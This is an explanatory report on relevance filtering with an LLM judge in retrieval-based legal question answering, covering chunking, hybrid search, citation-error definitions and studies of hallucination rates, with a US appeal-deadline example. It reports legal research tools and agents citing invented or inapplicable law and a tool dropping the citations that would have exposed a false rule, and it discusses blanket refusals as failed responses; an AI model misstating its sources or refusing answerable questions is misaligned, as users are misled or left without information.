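# Relevance filtering with an LLM judge in retrieval-based legal question answering

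## Invented and misapplied statutes in legal question answering with retrieval

A legal question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer that cites the law. Many of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a body of statutes and gives the results to a large language model to use in its answer. Some add a second language model call, the relevance judge, between the search and the answer. The judge decides whether each retrieved section bears on the question, and a relevance filter removes the sections it rejects. If nothing useful remains, the system can rewrite its query and search again.

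Search matters in law because statutes can change after a model's training data ends. Until the end of 2024, for example, a German tenant who objected to a landlord's notice of termination had to do so in a signed letter. Since January 1, 2025, an email is enough. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) built test questions from such amendments in *Asking For An Old Friend*. When given no statute text, the models they tested mostly applied the superseded rule, and did so confidently.

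Even when retrieval supplies the right text, the model's answer can cite the law wrongly in two ways. An invented citation refers to a provision that does not exist, or to wording that the provision does not contain. A misapplied citation refers to a real provision that does not govern the case or does not support the claim. Checking an official copy of the law exposes invented citations, but detecting misapplied ones requires comparing the provision with the facts of the case.

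### A question about an appeal deadline

*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) illustrates the difference with a person who lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs, a US government agency. The court entered judgment on May 1, 2026, and the question is whether the person has 30 days to file a notice of appeal.

A system could easily answer yes and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. In *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026), the copy published by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that provision does set a period of 30 days after entry of the judgment. But it also lists exceptions, and the first, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), gives any party 60 days if one of the parties is a US agency. The person therefore has 60 days from May 1, so the deadline is June 30 rather than May 31, before adjustments for weekends and holidays.

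The same two provisions also appear in statute, at 28 U.S.C. § 2107. In Civic Source's online copy, *Time for appeal to court of appeals*, subsection (a) sets the 30-day period and subsection (b) sets the 60-day period for cases where a party is the United States, one of its agencies, or, in certain circumstances, an officer or employee. Congress wrote the present subsection (b) in the *Appeal Time Clarification Act of 2011*, mainly to settle how the longer period applies to officials sued as individuals. The earlier wording (GPO, 2010) already gave 60 days when an agency was a party, so the amendment makes no difference to this question.

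Small changes in the facts can change the answer. The 30-day answer would be right if the case were against a private company. It would also be right where the government merely represents a private individual, according to the Justice Department's manual for its attorneys, which gives a veteran as its example. Certain motions after judgment restart the time to appeal under Rule 4(a)(4), and § 2107(d) excludes bankruptcy matters from the section.

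The two possible errors also differ in how much harm they do. A person who wrongly believes the limit is 30 days may give up on day 40, with 20 days left to appeal. A person who sued a private company and wrongly believes the limit is 60 days may file on day 45, which is too late, and must then persuade the court that excusable neglect or good cause justifies an extension.

### From a code to a cited answer

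Before a system can search a code, it has to cut the text into pieces. The crude method is to cut after a fixed number of tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. This can separate provisions that depend on each other, such as those in section 2107. Subsection (b) refers to "any such action" and to 60 days from "such entry", phrases that get their meaning from subsection (a). If the cut falls between the two subsections, the piece with (b) doesn't state what kind of action the rule covers or what event starts the 60 days, and the piece with (a) gives the 30-day period but only mentions that the section provides for exceptions.

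*StrucChunk* (Singh, Tripathi and Singh, 2026) splits text at section boundaries instead. It starts each piece with the names of the law and chapter and the section number, and appends short summaries of up to three provisions that the section refers to. A section stays whole unless it exceeds one and a half times the size limit, which comes to 768 tokens with the paper's settings. Section 2107 is short enough to stay whole, but Rule 4 runs to several pages and would be split, so its 30-day period could end up in a different piece from some of its exceptions.

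On India's Code of Criminal Procedure, this way of cutting the text put a correct section among the first five results for 80% of 501 questions, compared with 56% for ordinary cutting with the same search method. Some of that gain probably depends on the questions. Singh and colleagues attribute part of it to section numbers in the queries matching those in the heading trail, and a layperson with a legal problem seldom knows the section number. Their paper also has a placeholder where the agreement rate between its annotators should be.

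Next, an embedding model turns each piece into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system converts each question in the same way and compares it with every piece, usually by cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The system can therefore match a question about "challenging a court decision" to a provision on a "notice of appeal", even though the two share almost no words.

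Vector search is weaker at matching exact identifiers. A phrase such as "section 5 of the Companies Act 1994" carries little general meaning. Vector search alone missed exact section numbers in the system for Bangladeshi law described in *Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context* (2026). Many systems therefore run a keyword search alongside it. BM25, the standard formula for scoring keyword matches, gives a piece of text a higher score for each word it shares with the query, gives rare words more weight, and corrects for length.

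The system then has to merge two sets of scores. The Bangladeshi system adds them with fixed weights, 60% for the vector score and 40% for the keyword score. Singh and colleagues use only the ranks, giving each piece a total of 1/(60 + keyword rank) + 1/(60 + vector rank). This formula favors pieces that both searches rank high. For example, a piece that comes first in the keyword search and tenth in the vector search gets 1/61 + 1/70, or about 0.0307, while a piece that comes third in both gets 2/63, or about 0.0317.

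The search component, or retriever, returns the *k* highest-scoring sections from the merged list, where designers choose *k*. Prior and colleagues discard every version of a provision that was not in force on the date in the question, then use a *k* of six. The Bangladeshi system takes ten candidates, rescores each with a model that reads the question and the passage together, and keeps three.

These sections go into a prompt together with the question and some instructions. *Domain-Partitioned Hybrid RAG for Legal Reasoning* (2026) describes a system for Indian law with typical instructions, which are to answer only from the retrieved excerpts and to cite the relevant articles or sections. A model called the generator then receives the prompt and writes the answer. For the appeal question, a good prompt would contain both subsections of § 2107, perhaps with some related but unhelpful provisions,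 such as the deadlines for criminal appeals. A good answer would be 60 days, with a citation to § 2107(b).

Recall is the share of the needed passages that a search retrieves, and precision is the share of the retrieved passages that are needed. Suppose that a system has indexed the two subsections of § 2107 as separate passages and that answering the question requires both. The retriever returns five passages, including (a) but not (b). Recall is one out of two, or 50%, and precision is one out of five, or 20%. If the number of passages retrieved, *k*, rises to ten and (b) ranks ninth, recall reaches 100% and precision stays at 20%. At twenty passages, recall stays at 100% and precision falls to 10%.

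Published recall figures need care because researchers define recall differently. Singh and colleagues count a question as a success if at least one needed section is among the first *k*. By that count, the first search in the example would have been a complete success, although it found the 30-day provision and missed the 60-day one. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026), a study of Ontario tenancy law, reports a recall of 0.815 with five results and 0.889 with ten. The test had 27 questions, so the gain is about two questions.

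The relevance judge filters the retriever's results before they reach the generator. A designer can set *k* high, so that the results are likely to include the governing section (the provision that applies to the facts, place and date of the question), and rely on the judge to remove the rest. The judge lowers the precision of what reaches the generator when it keeps sections that do not help (false acceptances), and lowers recall when it discards sections that the answer needs (false rejections). No filter can restore a section that the retriever never found, so when the judge finds nothing useful, the system reformulates the query and searches again. *LegalMALR* (2026), on Chinese statutes, attributes the failure of first queries to users leaving out legal terms and to single questions that contain several legal issues under different provisions.

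### When a real citation fails

Invented citations are better known than misapplied ones. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had filed non-existent cases and quotations generated by ChatGPT. For statutes, *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a citation to Article 1300 of China's Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles. It contrasts this with a citation to Article 1062 as the rule on joint marital debts, when that article concerns joint marital property.

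*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) notes that the two problems call for different kinds of verification. A list of valid article numbers is enough to show that Article 1300 does not exist, but a person or model has to read Article 1062 and compare it with the claim. In *LegalCiteTrust*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) divide this reading into checking whether the answer describes the source faithfully and whether the source supports the claim it is cited for. They score each citation on existence, fidelity and applicability and multiply the three scores, so a zero on any one makes the total zero.

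With retrieval, fewer of a model's errors are invented statutes and more are real statutes misapplied. Asaria and colleagues told their model to cite only from the retrieved text, which all but rules out invented section numbers. When the ten results did not include the governing section, the model cited a real provision on a related topic, which would have passed a check that the provision exists. Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, likewise trace many of the false statements that people call hallucinations to failures of retrieval.

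Taranukhin and Shwartz judge a citation by *warrant*, a relation between a claim, an authority and a legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the proceedings. They apply it to consequential claims, meaning statements whose truth or falsity could plausibly change what the user does. A source warrants such a claim if it exists, supports the claim, applies in the relevant jurisdiction and setting, is current, and has the legal status that the answer gives it. A citation is invented if the source does not exist, and misapplied if the source exists but fails any other condition. For example, a California trial court's order would be misapplied in a housing dispute in British Columbia. An answer would also misapply a dissenting opinion or an agency's list of frequently asked questions if it presented either as binding law.

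"Current" has to mean in force on the date that matters for the case, because today's law may not be the law that governs. Prior and colleagues describe a German police officer who, in March 2017, ordered a blood test on a suspected drunk driver without asking the judge who was available. The order was unlawful, but an amendment of August 2017 now lets the police order such tests themselves in certain traffic cases, so a system that retrieves only today's text will classify the order as lawful.

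Applied to § 2107(a), cited for the claim "you have 30 days to appeal", the conditions give different results for two people who ask the same question:

| Test | Opponent is the Department of Veterans Affairs | Opponent is a private company |
|---|---|---|
| The provision exists | Yes | Yes |
| It is about the deadline for civil appeals | Yes | Yes |
| It is in force | Yes | Yes |
| It is a binding federal statute, as the answer implies | Yes | Yes |
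| It applies to these parties | No, subsection (b) does | Yes |
| It supports the claim | Only a narrower one, that 30 days is the ordinary period | Yes |

The second row covers topical relevance, which is not one of the five conditions but is included because search engines measure it. The 30-day provision is as topically relevant for the person it doesn't apply to as for the person it does. The level of detail in a citation matters too. An answer that gives 30 days and cites only "28 U.S.C. § 2107" names the correct section for both people, so a check that stops at section numbers would find no error. Zhou and colleagues put errors like this, where the article is right but the paragraph is wrong, in a separate category.

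A system can also respond badly without misapplying a citation. If it refuses to discuss deadlines at all, it misapplies no citation, but the person doesn't get information that the law plainly supplies. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore judge the response separately from the citation. In their view, a system should answer, narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, warn, correct a false premise, or abstain, depending on the case.

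A small pilot tested the labels on six questions, including the Veterans Affairs appeal, the same appeal against a private company, and a question about a landlord who will not repair the heating, from a user who does not say where they live. Each question has three answers: one that states a default rule, one that refuses or nearly refuses, and one that states only what the law supports. All 18 answers passed the checks for existence and topical relevance, but five of the six default-rule answers failed on warrant. The exception was the answer about the appeal against the private company, where the default rule governs. The six refusals made no unwarranted claims, but all of them failed as responses.

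Taranukhin and Shwartz designed the questions as stress tests, wrote the 18 answers themselves, and assigned the labels. The five failures out of six therefore can't be used to estimate how often a working system misapplies the law. The pilot shows that the labels can be told apart, since an answer can pass on existence and relevance and still fail on warrant. As a next step, they propose using 20 to 50 questions, with answers from several public systems and two annotators for each item.

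## How often legal systems with retrieval cite the law wrongly

*Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial legal research tools with retrieval in the spring of 2024 and reported the often-repeated figure that such tools made errors on 17% to 33% of questions. Other studies of legal citation report error rates from about 5% to 99%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted as an error, whether they counted whole answers or single citations, and how hard they made the questions.

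### Three commercial tools in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States, promoted retrieval as a remedy for hallucinations. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in one of its products. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues found no published data supporting these claims and tested them.

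The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick the ones the tools failed. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned law that varies by place or has changed over time, 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI and to two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they tested GPT-4 without retrieval. They ran the Westlaw queries from May 23 to 27, 2024, and all the others between March 22 and April 22.

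Graders with legal knowledge first decided whether each answer was correct. A single false statement made an answer incorrect. For the correct answers, they then checked whether the cited sources supported the main claims. A correct answer was *ungrounded* if it cited no sources, and *misgrounded* if its source did not support the claim or did not apply. For example, an answer that correctly said the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage would be misgrounded if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case on police questioning.

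The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was ungrounded or a refusal. Another grader relabeled 48 answers without seeing the first labels and agreed with those labels 85% of the time.

Only some misapplied citations fall into the misgrounded category. If the person who lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs gets the answer "60 days" with a citation to § 2107(a), the 30-day provision, that answer is misgrounded. If the answer is "30 days" with the same citation, the graders would mark it incorrect and not classify the citation. The overall hallucination rate covers both cases, but also invented provisions and plain factual mistakes.

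Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately and 18% incompletely, and hallucinating on 17%. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and 25% incompletely, and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on 17%, but it answered 62% incompletely and only 19% accurately. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%, according to the chart reproduced in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

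A tool can lower its hallucination rate by answering fewer questions. When incomplete answers are excluded, the share of answers that are hallucinated is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 47% for Ask Practical Law AI. Longer answers also have more chances to contain a false statement, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

Some of the errors were invented citations. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that does not exist. The paragraph's wording seems to have come from a 1996 court decision the tool had retrieved.

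Other errors involved real sources. When asked about deadlines under Bankruptcy Rule 4004, Lexis+ AI described and cited a case about tax court deadlines under a different statute. It presented a Missouri ban on unauthorized camping on state land as law, citing the state supreme court decision that had struck it down. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real but obscure case decided by another judge.

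The researchers therefore consider LexisNexis's advertised claim true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. They point out that a tool could meet that standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case.

To find likely causes, Magesh and colleagues compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved. A hallucination could have more than one cause. For Lexis+ AI, poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations, inapplicable authority (such as an overruled case or one from the wrong jurisdiction) to 38%, and reasoning errors to 28%. Westlaw's tool more often retrieved useful material but misread it. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations and poor retrieval to 20%. A relevance filter changes only what reaches the generator, so it could plausibly have prevented more of the hallucinations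 in Lexis+ AI than in Westlaw's tool.

Many of Westlaw's answers also stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out cases that Westlaw's database marks as bad law. If so, filtering the citations left the false statement in the answer and removed the citation that would have shown the reader it was false.

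The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so the rates do not estimate how often lawyers get a wrong answer in daily work. Only the vendors know what their customers usually ask. The comparison with GPT-4 is also imperfect because GPT-4 was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have raised its error rate. LLRX notes that GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time in an earlier Stanford study, which used different questions. With 202 questions, the sampling error is about five to seven points in either direction, so small differences mean little. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI gave Westlaw's rate as more than 34% in its summary of the preprint, slightly above the published 33%.

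The products have also changed. The researchers saw answers change even during the study, particularly those from Lexis+ AI. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (April 2026) advised caution with the results because the study appeared to have tested older versions. The study is good evidence that retrieval had not eliminated false answers by spring 2024, but its percentages should not be quoted as error rates for current products.

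### Counting errors about statutes

Grading by hand limits how many answers researchers can check. Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, automated the grading for Chinese statutes. Their test has 1,988 questions. The civil questions, on subjects such as inheritance and marriage, come mainly from a law firm's telephone and online consultations, and the criminal questions come from court judgments. Two of their measures correspond roughly to the two kinds of wrong citation.

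The *non-hallucinated statute rate* is aimed at invented citations. Software extracts the statutes quoted in an answer, finds the most similar provision in a database of real statutes for each, and compares the two. A statute passes only if the name of the law, the article number and the wording are all correct:

Non-hallucinated statute rate = statutes with correct name, number and wording / all statutes extracted

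If an answer quotes four articles, one with the wrong number and another with garbled text, its error rate is 50%. The extraction can miss citations that give a name and number but no content, because the language model that extracts citations when simple pattern matching fails is instructed to ignore them.

Most models scored very low. GPT-4o reached 16%, Llama 3.1 405B 5% and GPT-4o-mini 0.8%. The best result was 38%, from a 9-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues had trained on legal questions and answers. But these models recited statutes from memory rather than retrieving them, and a statute failed if its wording was off, even when the number and general sense were right. GPT-4o scored 9.3 out of 10 on a separate measure of whether the advice agreed with the law, so its low statute rate reflects word-for-word recall more than the quality of its advice.

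The *statute relevance rate* is meant to detect citations of real provisions that do not fit the question. Despite its name, it is an average of scores from 0 to 10 assigned by a language model. If the statute is quoted accurately, the model gives it 10 for answering the question directly, 5 for helping somewhat and 0 for not helping. If the quotation contains errors, the model instead compares its content with a reference statute, so a flawed quotation can still earn credit for useful legal knowledge.

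A model can become more accurate at quoting statutes while the statutes it quotes become slightly less relevant to the questions. The first stage of training raised the non-hallucinated statute rate of a small model, Qwen2 7B, from 7.5% to 24.2%, while its relevance score fell from 5.6 to 5.2.

Both measures agreed fairly well with human judgment. Three lawyers reviewed 100 answers, and their majority view matched the automatic check for hallucinated statutes 98% of the time. The lawyers' relevance scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's.

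Neither measure tests for an exception that displaces the rule. In the Veterans Affairs example, an exact quotation of § 2107(a) would pass the first measure and could score high on the second.

Hu and colleagues also gave several models the top three statutes from a search, but they scored those answers only on similarity to a reference answer. The results were mixed. On METEOR, a measure of word overlap, GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.290 to 0.334 and GPT-4o fell from 0.348 to 0.337. The comparison doesn't show whether retrieval reduced either kind of citation error.

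### What the law text changed in Japanese exam answers

Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, measured how citations changed when models received the law. They gave 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams to three models under three conditions, which produced 189 answers. The models saw the question alone, the question with sample answers from earlier exams, or the question with sample answers and the relevant articles of law. An author with legal training selected those articles by hand, so the third condition resembles a system whose retriever makes almost no mistakes.

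A law school graduate checked every mention of a law or precedent. A mention counted as hallucinated if its name or number did not match a real source, or if the content it quoted contradicted the original. The models hallucinated 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8%) and 295 of 441 mentions of precedents (66.9%). Error rates for case law are therefore a poor guide to error rates for statutes. This is another reason for caution with the results for commercial tools, which were tested on many questions about court decisions.

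The 14.8% and 66.9% pool all three conditions. The rates for each condition, in turn, combine laws and precedents:

| Model | Question only | With sample answers | With sample answers and law text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7% | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% | 17.6% | 5.1% |
| All mentions pooled | 29.0% | 24.3% | 15.0% |

Adding the law text to the sample answers cut the pooled hallucination rate from 24.3% to 15.0%, but the gain varied widely by model. Claude 3 Opus's hallucinated mentions fell from 53 to 18 even though it cited more sources overall, while GPT-4o's count hardly changed. The added text included articles but not precedents, so some of the remaining errors are probably invented precedents that it could not have prevented.

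Providing the law text reduced complaints about statutes more than complaints about how the models applied the law. Law professors graded 189 essay answers and could add comments, which they did for 104. With sample answers alone, 34% of the commented answers drew a complaint about missing or incorrect statutes, compared with 17% with the law text. Complaints about weak application of the law to the facts fell only from 31% to 28%. Claude 3 Opus's average mark rose from 30 to 37 out of 100, but the other two models gained about one point each.

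These comparisons of comments use about 35 answers per condition, and a single expert graded each subject. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Even so, the pattern fits the Ontario tenancy study by Asaria and colleagues, where the model still misapplied real sections. Choi and colleagues' hallucination count would not include such errors, because an essay that quotes a real article correctly but applies it to the wrong facts contains no hallucinated mention.

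### Agents that run their own searches

The highest rates come from tests of agents, systems in which a language model decides when to search and which tools to use. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published results for 18 combinations of model and agent software on LexAgentHallu, their set of 3,414 questions on Chinese law. The share of runs with at least one error ranged from 89.0% for the best combination, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 98.7% for the worst, which used the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

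The benchmark counts errors anywhere in a run, including in the intermediate reasoning and the use of tools. It distinguishes 27 types of error, from citing a nonexistent statute to calling the wrong tool. Nineteen of these types concern the law itself, and between 87.5% and 94.4% of runs contained at least one such error. Even among runs that correctly answered a question with a fixed answer, 68% contained a legal error.

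The choice of questions also pushed the rates up. For closed-ended questions, Zhou and colleagues had six models attempt each candidate four times and kept it only if all 24 attempts failed. This filter favors questions that are likely to produce errors, so the results do not describe ordinary use. The researchers did not apply it to open-ended questions, many of which they selected for the quality of the question and reference answer.

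A language model also did the grading, using a checklist for each question that legal experts had reviewed. It agreed with human experts on 87% of decisions. That is reasonable for a single decision, but small error rates add up when one flag is enough to fail a run. For example, if the grader wrongly flagged 5% of error types and these mistakes were independent, a flawless run checked for 15 types would fail 54% of the time. The agreement figure does not separate false alarms from missed errors, so the size of this effect is unknown.

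The agents had tools for searching the statutes, looking up the exact text of an article, and checking whether an article applied to the facts, which is the task of a relevance judge. But the agents usually chose whether to use these tools, so the results do not show how well a compulsory filter would work.

LawThinker, one of the agent frameworks, has a separate verification stage. With GPT-5.4, 90.0% of its runs had at least one legal error, compared with 90.3% under ReAct, a simpler framework that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Errors in planning, memory or tool use occurred in 46.2% of runs under LawThinker and 60.1% under ReAct. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, both rates were slightly higher under LawThinker than under ReAct. These rates count runs with any error, so LawThinker could have reduced the number of errors per run without lowering them.

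LexAgentHallu has separate categories for fabricated sources and for real sources wrongly applied, but its overall rates of 89% to 99% combine these with all the other types, so they can't be divided into invented and misapplied citations. Studies also differ in what they count as fabricated. If an agent cites Article 35 when the correct provision is Article 36, Zhou and colleagues class the error as misapplication, while Hu and colleagues treat a wrong article number as a hallucinated statute.

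### One question under four definitions

The Veterans Affairs appeal shows how much the definitions matter. The correct answer is 60 days under § 2107(b). The table applies each study's rules to three possible answers, assuming the first two quote § 2107(a) accurately.

| Answer | Magesh and colleagues | Hu and colleagues, statute rate | Choi and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
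| "30 days", quoting § 2107(a) | Error: incorrect | No error | No error | Error: wrong paragraph and wrong deadline |
| "60 days", quoting § 2107(a) | Error: misgrounded | No error | No error | Error: wrong paragraph |
| "60 days", quoting a section that does not exist | Error: misgrounded | Error | Error | Error: fabricated source |

The first answer is the most harmful of the three, but it would have no errors under two of the four counts. A system could therefore score well on either of those two counts and still misapply the law often.

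### Errors that reach the courts

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about filings that contained AI-generated falsehoods, typically citations to cases that do not exist. The database documents errors in actual practice and their consequences, but the number of entries is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no falsehoods.

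Court records also probably undercount misapplied citations. An opposing lawyer who looks up an invented case finds nothing and can tell the judge. Citing a real provision that does not govern the dispute, however, looks like an ordinary weak argument. Even if someone notices the error, they may not be able to tell whether a model or a person made it.

Most filings do not show whether a lawyer's AI tool used retrieval. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, according to Magesh and colleagues. But disclosing the use of AI does not by itself show whether the model searched a legal database, so sanctions for invented citations can't be used to measure how well retrieval prevents them.

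## How irrelevant and missing sections lead to wrong answers

The search can fail the person who lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs in three ways. It may return the governing section, § 2107(b), along with similar deadlines for criminal and bankruptcy appeals that do not apply. It may return those deadlines without § 2107(b). Or it may return § 2107(b) without another provision that changes its effect. For example, if the person filed a motion that restarts the time to appeal, an answer based on § 2107(b) alone counts the 60 days from the wrong date, because the restart provision is in Rule 4(a)(4).

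A relevance filter only removes text, so its value depends on how much harm irrelevant sections do compared with sections the retriever missed.

### Similar sections beside the governing one

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly an irrelevant passage misleads a model. They gave the model a question and one passage that did not contain the answer, with instructions to reply "NO-RESPONSE" in that situation. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

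Distracting effect = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE"

They called passages scoring above 0.8 hard distractors and those below 0.2 weak ones. Then they placed one distractor next to a passage that contained the answer and tested seven open-weight models on general-knowledge questions. With the right passage alone, the models answered 79% to 84% correctly. Adding a weak distractor lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and adding a hard one lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, had the smallest drop from a hard distractor, 5.9 points.

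One question was which movie has the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor passage mentioned a popular but mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and a small model gave that title as its answer.

Better search does not remove this problem. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those further down, and that a second ranking step made the top ones more distracting on average. They argue that an irrelevant passage that the search ranks highly is also likely to mislead the generator. They also found that the same passages tend to mislead different models. They did not test a relevance judge, but a judge is also a language model, so the irrelevant passages it wrongly accepts may be among the most misleading.

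Distractors do much less harm when each passage states plainly what it covers. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used short passages that were true but concerned the wrong year, place or entity. For example, a question about California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015 might come with the figure for January 1, 2016. The questions were multiple choice, with "insufficient information" as one option. Six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters answered without reasoning first. The main results cover only questions that a model had already answered correctly from memory. When the models were given both the right passage and the misleading one, they chose the misleading answer only 0.9% of the time.

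Statutes are often less explicit than these passages. Section 2107(a) mentions exceptions but does not say that suits against federal agencies are one of them. Losses in practice could therefore be closer to those Amiraz and colleagues measured.

Wang and colleagues also tested false passages, which gave the wrong figure for the right year and place. Even when the right passage was also present, the false one misled the models 21% of the time (38% when it came first and 4% when it came second). An undated old version of a statute resembles such a passage, because it presents a superseded rule as current law. Discarding versions not in force on the relevant date, as Prior and colleagues do before retrieval, may therefore prevent more errors than removing off-topic sections.

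### Similar sections without the governing one

Errors are far more common when the right text is missing. When given only a passage that was true but about the wrong year, place or entity, the models in the same test chose the misleading answer 29.3% of the time, the correct answer 57% of the time and "insufficient information" 12% of the time. They had answered all these questions correctly without any text, so the passage caused the errors. OLMo-2-13B was misled 73% of the time, while the other five models averaged about 21%.

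On a sample of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues separately asked the models whether each passage applied to the question, which is the task of a relevance judge. The models detected only 62% of the mismatches, although every passage stated its year, place or entity. Even for passages that a model correctly labeled as not applying, it gave the misleading answer 20% of the time when it received the question and passage in a separate request.

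This last result supports using a separate filter, because a generator may use a passage that the same model would reject if asked about it directly. A filter removes the passages the model rejects. However, the 62% figure suggests that small models can be poor judges.

An alternative that takes less compute is to instruct the generator to use only applicable text and otherwise abstain. This cut misleading answers from 29% to 15%, but abstentions rose from 12% to 78% and correct answers fell from 57% to 7%. The instruction required abstaining in these cases, but accuracy also fell, from 99% to 94%, when the right passage was present beside the misleading one.

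A passage can be on topic without containing enough information to answer the question. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of asking which laboratory housed the room 404 that the "404" error for missing web pages is supposedly named after. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is highly relevant but does not name the laboratory.

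Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call the retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. They labeled 115 difficult questions with accompanying text by hand and sorted the models' answers into correct, wrong and abstained:

| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Abstained, insufficient text |
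|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |

All three models, which date from 2024, abstained on at least half of the 52 questions with insufficient text, but two of them gave wrong answers to more than a third. With so few questions, each answer changes these rates by about two percentage points.

Retrieved text can also make a model less likely to abstain. On public question sets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Some of that drop is an improvement, because the text often supplied the answer. But Gemma, a smaller model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. Giving such a model no retrieved text would be safer than giving it sections that resemble the question but don't help answer it.

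Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would be too strict, because leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly by using their memory, guessing between two options or filling a small gap in the text. Joren and colleagues therefore combined a sufficiency label with the model's confidence estimate. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%.

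A language model can do the labeling. Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. But the definition requires only a plausible answer, which may be wrong. For the Veterans Affairs appeal, § 2107(a) supports a plausible answer of 30 days, so a model checking sufficiency could accept that section unless the mention of exceptions prompts it to look further.

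### Retrieval failures in a test on criminal law

Butler and Butler's Legal RAG Bench measures how much legal answers depend on the search. It has 4,876 passages from the Criminal Charge Book, a reference work for judges in the Australian state of Victoria, and 100 questions written by experts. The questions deliberately use different words from the passages that answer them. Butler and Butler paired each of three embedding models with each of two generators to separate the effect of the search from that of the writing.

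They checked whether the search returned the labeled passage, whether the retrieved text supported the answer, and whether the answer was correct. The rules for classing errors apply in this order:

1. If the retrieved text does not support the answer, the error is a hallucination, even if the answer happens to be correct.
2. If the text supports the answer but the answer is wrong, and the search missed the labeled passage, it is a retrieval error.
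3. If the text supports the answer but the answer is wrong, and the search found the labeled passage, it is a reasoning error.

A hallucination in this sense differs from an invented citation. If a system faithfully repeats a real passage that does not govern the question, the misapplied citation counts as a retrieval or reasoning error under these rules.

| Embedding model | Labeled passage found | Correct answers | Hallucinations, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hallucinations, GPT-5.2 |
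|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 94% | 5% | 3% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 76.5% | 4% | 13% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 74% | 8% | 18% |

The choice of embedding model changed correctness by up to 20 points, while the choice of generator changed it by less than two. Many answers were correct without the labeled passage (at least 24.5% of all answers with Text Embedding 3 Large), probably because other passages also helped or the generators already knew the law.

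The average hallucination rate was 5.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.3% for GPT-5.2. The table only partly supports Butler and Butler's inference that poor retrieval leads generators to invent facts. GPT-5.2 hallucinated much more with the two weaker embedding models than with Kanon 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro hallucinated slightly less with Text Embedding 3 Large than with Kanon 2, even though Text Embedding 3 Large found the labeled passage far less often. The two weaker embedding models found the passage about equally often but led to different hallucination rates. Three embedding models and two generators are too few to establish a general link.

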